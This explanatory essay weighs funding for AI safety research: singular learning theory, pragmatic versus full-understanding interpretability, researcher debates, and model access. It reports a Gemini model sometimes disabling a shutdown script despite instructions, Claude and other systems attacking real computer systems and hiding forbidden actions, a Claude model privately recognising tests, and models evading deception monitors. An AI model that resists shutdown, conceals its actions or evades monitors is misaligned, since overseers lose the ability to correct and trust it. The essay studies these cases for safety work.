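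Governments have different reasons for funding this work. The British government's AI Security Institute supports outside research through its Alignment Project, whose learning theory agenda mentions SLT several times. The institute asks whether LLC estimates made during training can predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty, and whether susceptibilities could reveal what change in the training data would bring out a particular behavior. The agenda includes an argument for preferring such work to interpretability: frontier models are hard to interpret while people are using them, so the most practical way to prevent bad behavior in new situations is to shape what the models learn.

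But UK AISI organizes its agenda by problem, and SLT has to compete with other approaches to each one. For example, one problem is to find the few quantities that distinguish one phase of training from another, and UK AISI proposes the LLC as a candidate. Ordinary curvature would solve the problem just as well if it distinguished the phases, and in Pythia-1B it captured nearly everything that the local LLC estimates did.

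### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith et al., 2025) recommends that projects usually start from a real safety goal and then find a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that would count as progress toward that goal. Researchers should first try the methods that take the least effort, even if these have nothing to do with a model's internals.

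Their example is a model that solved math problems one at a time in a computer terminal. The team told the model that it would be shut down before it could finish, but left it able to disable the shutdown script. It sometimes disabled the script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it, though its behavior looked like self-protection. When they added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they had their explanation without examining the model's neurons.

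The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was one reason for the change. It had spent much of 2024 improving them, and measured progress mainly by how accurately they copied a model's activity. Nanda and Smith now think this was a mistake, because nobody knew how small the copying error had to be before an SAE became useful. They learned more from trying to detect harmful requests, where a linear probe did better than SAEs. They still consider SAEs good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but they think the results didn't justify the amount of work the field was putting in. Their judgment is therefore about the value of adding another researcher.

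Nanda's team wanted to imitate the successful audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which he put first among the case studies in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Complete understanding still seemed far out of reach to them.

The strategy also depends on Nanda and Smith's beliefs that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, may come fairly soon, and that the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models. They acknowledge that someone who expects very different systems could reasonably prefer more basic research on deep learning. So two people could agree about every experiment on SAEs and still disagree about the new strategy.

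SLT does badly by these standards, at least for now. Nanda and Smith hold projects on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard, because such models may have quirks that don't carry over to large ones. GPT-2 Small, which they count as tiny, is about 40 times as large as the model in which Hoogland and colleagues found their stages. They don't object to complicated theory as such, and write that a method from SLT would be "fantastic" if it verifiably worked on an important task. The nearest candidate so far is reweighting a reward model's training data, which hardly changed the model's overall score.

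### Anthropic's change a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team had spent years on the long-term goal that DeepMind's team gave up. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now favors work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons concern new demands on the team more than disappointment. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. People wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time, and interpretability researchers were well placed to investigate. Models were also getting better at solving problems without written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

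This last point weakens part of the case for simple methods. DeepMind's team could explain the shutdown behavior with little effort because Gemini's confusion was visible in its written reasoning. If future models reason without writing it down, researchers will need tools for reading internal activity, even to answer questions they could once settle by reading text. Both teams became more practical, but Lindsey's reasons for doing so imply a larger role for interpretability.

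Technical progress also made a shorter horizon more attractive. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this with two copies of a language model. One copy turns the numbers that make up a model's activity into a written description. The other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards both for accuracy.

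This objective doesn't require the description to be true, so researchers have to check it independently. But in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested and didn't say so. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on such tools, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

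An 18-month limit is strict. Nearly two years passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about two years between the first SLT experiments on language models and the reward model. A funder who applied the limit rigidly at the start would have rejected both lines of research. The limit may make more sense in 2026, when researchers have better tools and AI systems do some of the work. It also makes sense for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon, as in the example of the ten-year bet.

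### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He said this was his own opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's team.

Gao compares partial methods to finding a software bug by adding print statements. Each statement gives the programmer a little information, but together they can mislead. A proper debugger lets the programmer see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao expects full understanding to help most where a model's behavior fits several explanations, as it would if the model were scheming.

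Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models, while Nanda and Smith expect the opposite. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning when developers change how they build models. Someone who knows why the method works has a better chance of predicting which changes will break it.

Gao argues that progress toward full understanding can be measured, though critics often say it can't. Researchers can write an explanation of a feature, replace the feature's real activity with what the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs well. They can also scramble everything that a proposed circuit treats as irrelevant. On the strictest tests of this kind, every existing method scores zero. Gao takes this to mean that the field has a clear target and plenty of room to improve. A skeptical funder could take the same result as evidence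 that the target is out of reach, so the tests alone can't show how likely the program is to succeed.

The trend is more encouraging. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behavior of a language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500 channels, even without including the MLPs. Gao's team can now explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, as Gao partly concedes, because the team trained new models to be readable and didn't have to explain an existing one. Gao plans to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and continue from there.

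One commenter doubted that "full understanding" is possible, because a large model contains more detail about the world than any person can hold. Asking one question at a time doesn't help much, since a hidden structure anywhere in the model might make an answer wrong. The commenter had once hoped that researchers could approximately rule out such surprises, but became less hopeful after experience with components that take over when others fail and components that push against the right answer. Pythia-1B's bracket circuit, for example, contains both kinds. The commenter argued that a goal modest enough to achieve would be hard to distinguish from pragmatic interpretability.

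Another commenter supported Gao with an argument about how much each approach could achieve. If developers find an internal signal of deception and use it to correct their models, they favor models that deceive without producing the signal. The better they get at removing visible deception, the less useful the signal becomes. Developers can slow this down by checking the signal only occasionally instead of training on it directly, but the method is still limited. Someone who understood where the deception came from could fix the cause, and that fix might be harder for a model to evade.

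That argument seems right about the size of the benefit, but it doesn't make the benefit more likely to arrive in time, which the commenter addressed separately. Much of the disagreement over which research agendas are promising is about how many years are left. The commenter counts an agenda as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, whereas Lindsey's team would now prioritize work that produces benefits within 18 months.

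### Planning for impact

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to how Nanda and Smith make decisions. In a comment on their post, he argued that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that researchers who keep asking how their work will have an impact become less likely to make such contributions. Newton, for example, couldn't have predicted how mechanics would benefit the world, especially before he invented it. Ngo thought that researchers across much of AI safety habitually aim only for small improvements, though he later clarified that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of the work he was criticizing.

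If Ngo is right, the expected-value formula is part of the problem. Nobody can estimate the benefit of a discovery not yet imagined, so a funder who insists on an estimate will tend to enter a number close to zero.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that many people believe small improvements can reduce the risk substantially. In Shah's opinion, the vast majority of progress happens this way, so anyone who thinks incremental work could be enough should generally favor it. Shah and Ngo differ mainly over whether partial solutions add up. Ten useful tools may be worth little if safety requires one deep discovery, but if each tool removes a tenth of the remaining risk, together they remove about 65% of the original risk.

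Newton is also a biased example, because people remember the curious researchers whose work changed the world and forget those who found nothing. Watanabe's two decades of work on singular models resemble the story Ngo tells, since the work wasn't meant for language models, but nobody knows yet whether it will make AI safer.

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI risk, raised a different objection, that curiosity was also a main driver of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, but the field put this aside when it began to build ever larger networks and pursue easily measured scores. Even if Ngo is right about the history, a deeper theory might also help people who aren't careful, and Murfet had the same worry about SLT.

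Nanda and Smith partly anticipated Ngo's complaint. They accept that basic research may produce a few enormous successes that planning would miss, and agree that some of the field should do it. Their team tries to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working, and researchers should continue after that only if they actively decide to. Two weeks is a reasonable trial for an experiment on an existing model, but a funder would learn almost nothing from two weeks of trying to bound the error in Watanabe's formula. Nanda and Smith say that slower kinds of research should get longer trials.

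### Does a theory make an experiment worth more?

In forum discussions of SLT, a skeptic asks why finding phase transitions would help with alignment. A developer wants to know whether a model will deceive people, and can't learn that from a bend in a curve of LLC estimates. An advocate replies that experiments confirming a theory support more conclusions than isolated experiments do.

Suppose a dropped stone falls 4.9 meters in one second. If the distance fallen grows with the square of time, this measurement also implies that a stone will fall 44.1 meters in three seconds, even if nobody has tested it. Similarly, if SLT is correct, a few careful experiments on small networks could support predictions about large ones.

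The reply is sound as a general point about science, but it helps SLT only to the extent that the experiments confirm SLT. Suppose stages in training were 90% likely if the Bayesian account is right and 80% likely if the dynamical account is right. Observing the stages would then multiply the odds in favor of the Bayesian account by only 1.125. (The percentages are invented, but both accounts predict stages.) An experiment in which the two accounts make opposite predictions would provide much stronger evidence, so the number of examples at which the polygon network switches solutions is a better test than the existence of stages.

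Skeptics can also point to learning-rate transfer, which worked although its theory was wrong about much of what happens in the hidden layers. Someone who has seen several theories succeed for the wrong reasons will treat SLT's experiments as weak evidence for the theory, while someone from mathematics or physics, where a good theory often extends far beyond its first tests, will treat them as stronger evidence. This difference could easily change a funder's estimate of SLT's chances by a factor of two or three, and no single experiment is likely to settle the disagreement.

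Gao doesn't treat theory as a rival to interpretability. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* lists SLT among the exciting directions beyond circuits because it could explain how models generalize.

### What others already fund

Several people in these debates agree on more than the titles of their pieces suggest. The commenter who called full understanding unattainable liked most of the research that aims for it and wanted it in the overall portfolio. Another commenter was glad OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches. Nanda and Smith think curiosity-driven research attracts more people than its value justifies, so the next researcher should do something more practical, but they don't think ambitious work should stop.

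That recommendation depends on what everyone else is doing. At Timaeus's 2025 funding of about $310,000 per person, the 100 to 200 people doing reverse-engineering work would cost $31 million to $63 million a year. A funder with $2.5 million could double Timaeus or expand the reverse-engineering work by about 4–8%. If each doubling of a given program adds the same amount of value, doubling interpretability would have to be worth 9 to 18 times as much as doubling SLT for the money to do equal good in either.

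A funder could believe that interpretability is five times as valuable and still give the $2.5 million to SLT. But the calculation assumes that Timaeus could find eight more people as good as its current staff, and that returns follow the same curve in both programs. If SLT's samplers don't measure what the theory describes, doubling the staff who use them won't help much until someone fixes that.

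The recommendation can also go out of date. In December 2025 Nanda and Smith called practical work with measurable goals the most neglected part of interpretability. A year later, Anthropic's team had moved toward such work, and OpenAI had brought in Goodfire to help debug its training runs. Some of the people who used to work toward complete understanding have left that work. By Nanda and Smith's reasoning, an additional researcher would now contribute more to this ambitious research than in 2025, though perhaps still less than to practical work.

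### Access, incentives and grants

Some differences in allocation would remain even if everyone agreed about the odds, because employees of an AI company can inspect the internals of its best models and outsiders usually can't. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced an exception in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* for four outside organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access depends on the assessment and can include model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

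SLT researchers would benefit greatly from such access, because the theory's most distinctive claims are about how a model changes during training, and testing them requires many saved checkpoints. None of the four organizations specializes in SLT, and the researchers who do must rely on open models like Pythia. Their evidence comes from the small models that Nanda and Smith distrust partly because they lack access to larger ones.

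Access also affects what other people can learn. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Apollo will publish two reports, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. A funder outside OpenAI may therefore see that interpretability is in demand but be unable to check how well it worked.

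Gao observes that explaining a circuit under a stricter test is harder but doesn't make the paper look more impressive than earlier ones, so few researchers bother. Nanda and Smith admit that they and their colleagues have been drawn to intellectually satisfying techniques when simple ones would have worked. Both incentives lead researchers to produce more explanations than anyone has tested properly. Theory has a similar problem, since a mathematician can publish a correct theorem about singular models whether or not it applies to the models companies train.

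Reputation may also influence allocation. Dan Hendrycks, who left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety, blamed its long dominance partly on a "genius worship culture." Hendrycks can fairly claim to have been skeptical early, but that doesn't establish why others were enthusiastic. Many of them reasonably argued that almost nobody had tried the method on a large model, so a few years of work would teach the field a lot.

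Finally, a research group that depends on grants has to show results before the money runs out. *PIRAMID progress and plans* comes from a small research organization that has a learning theory team and is looking for support to expand. The organization cites its results so far as evidence that it is viable and sets targets for the next 6–12 months, while warning that some of its bets will need revision. Those targets help a funder notice a failing project early, but they also push theorists toward problems they can finish in a year. A funder who thinks SLT needs ten years could offer a longer grant, with reviews along the way, without changing any estimate of SLT's odds of success.
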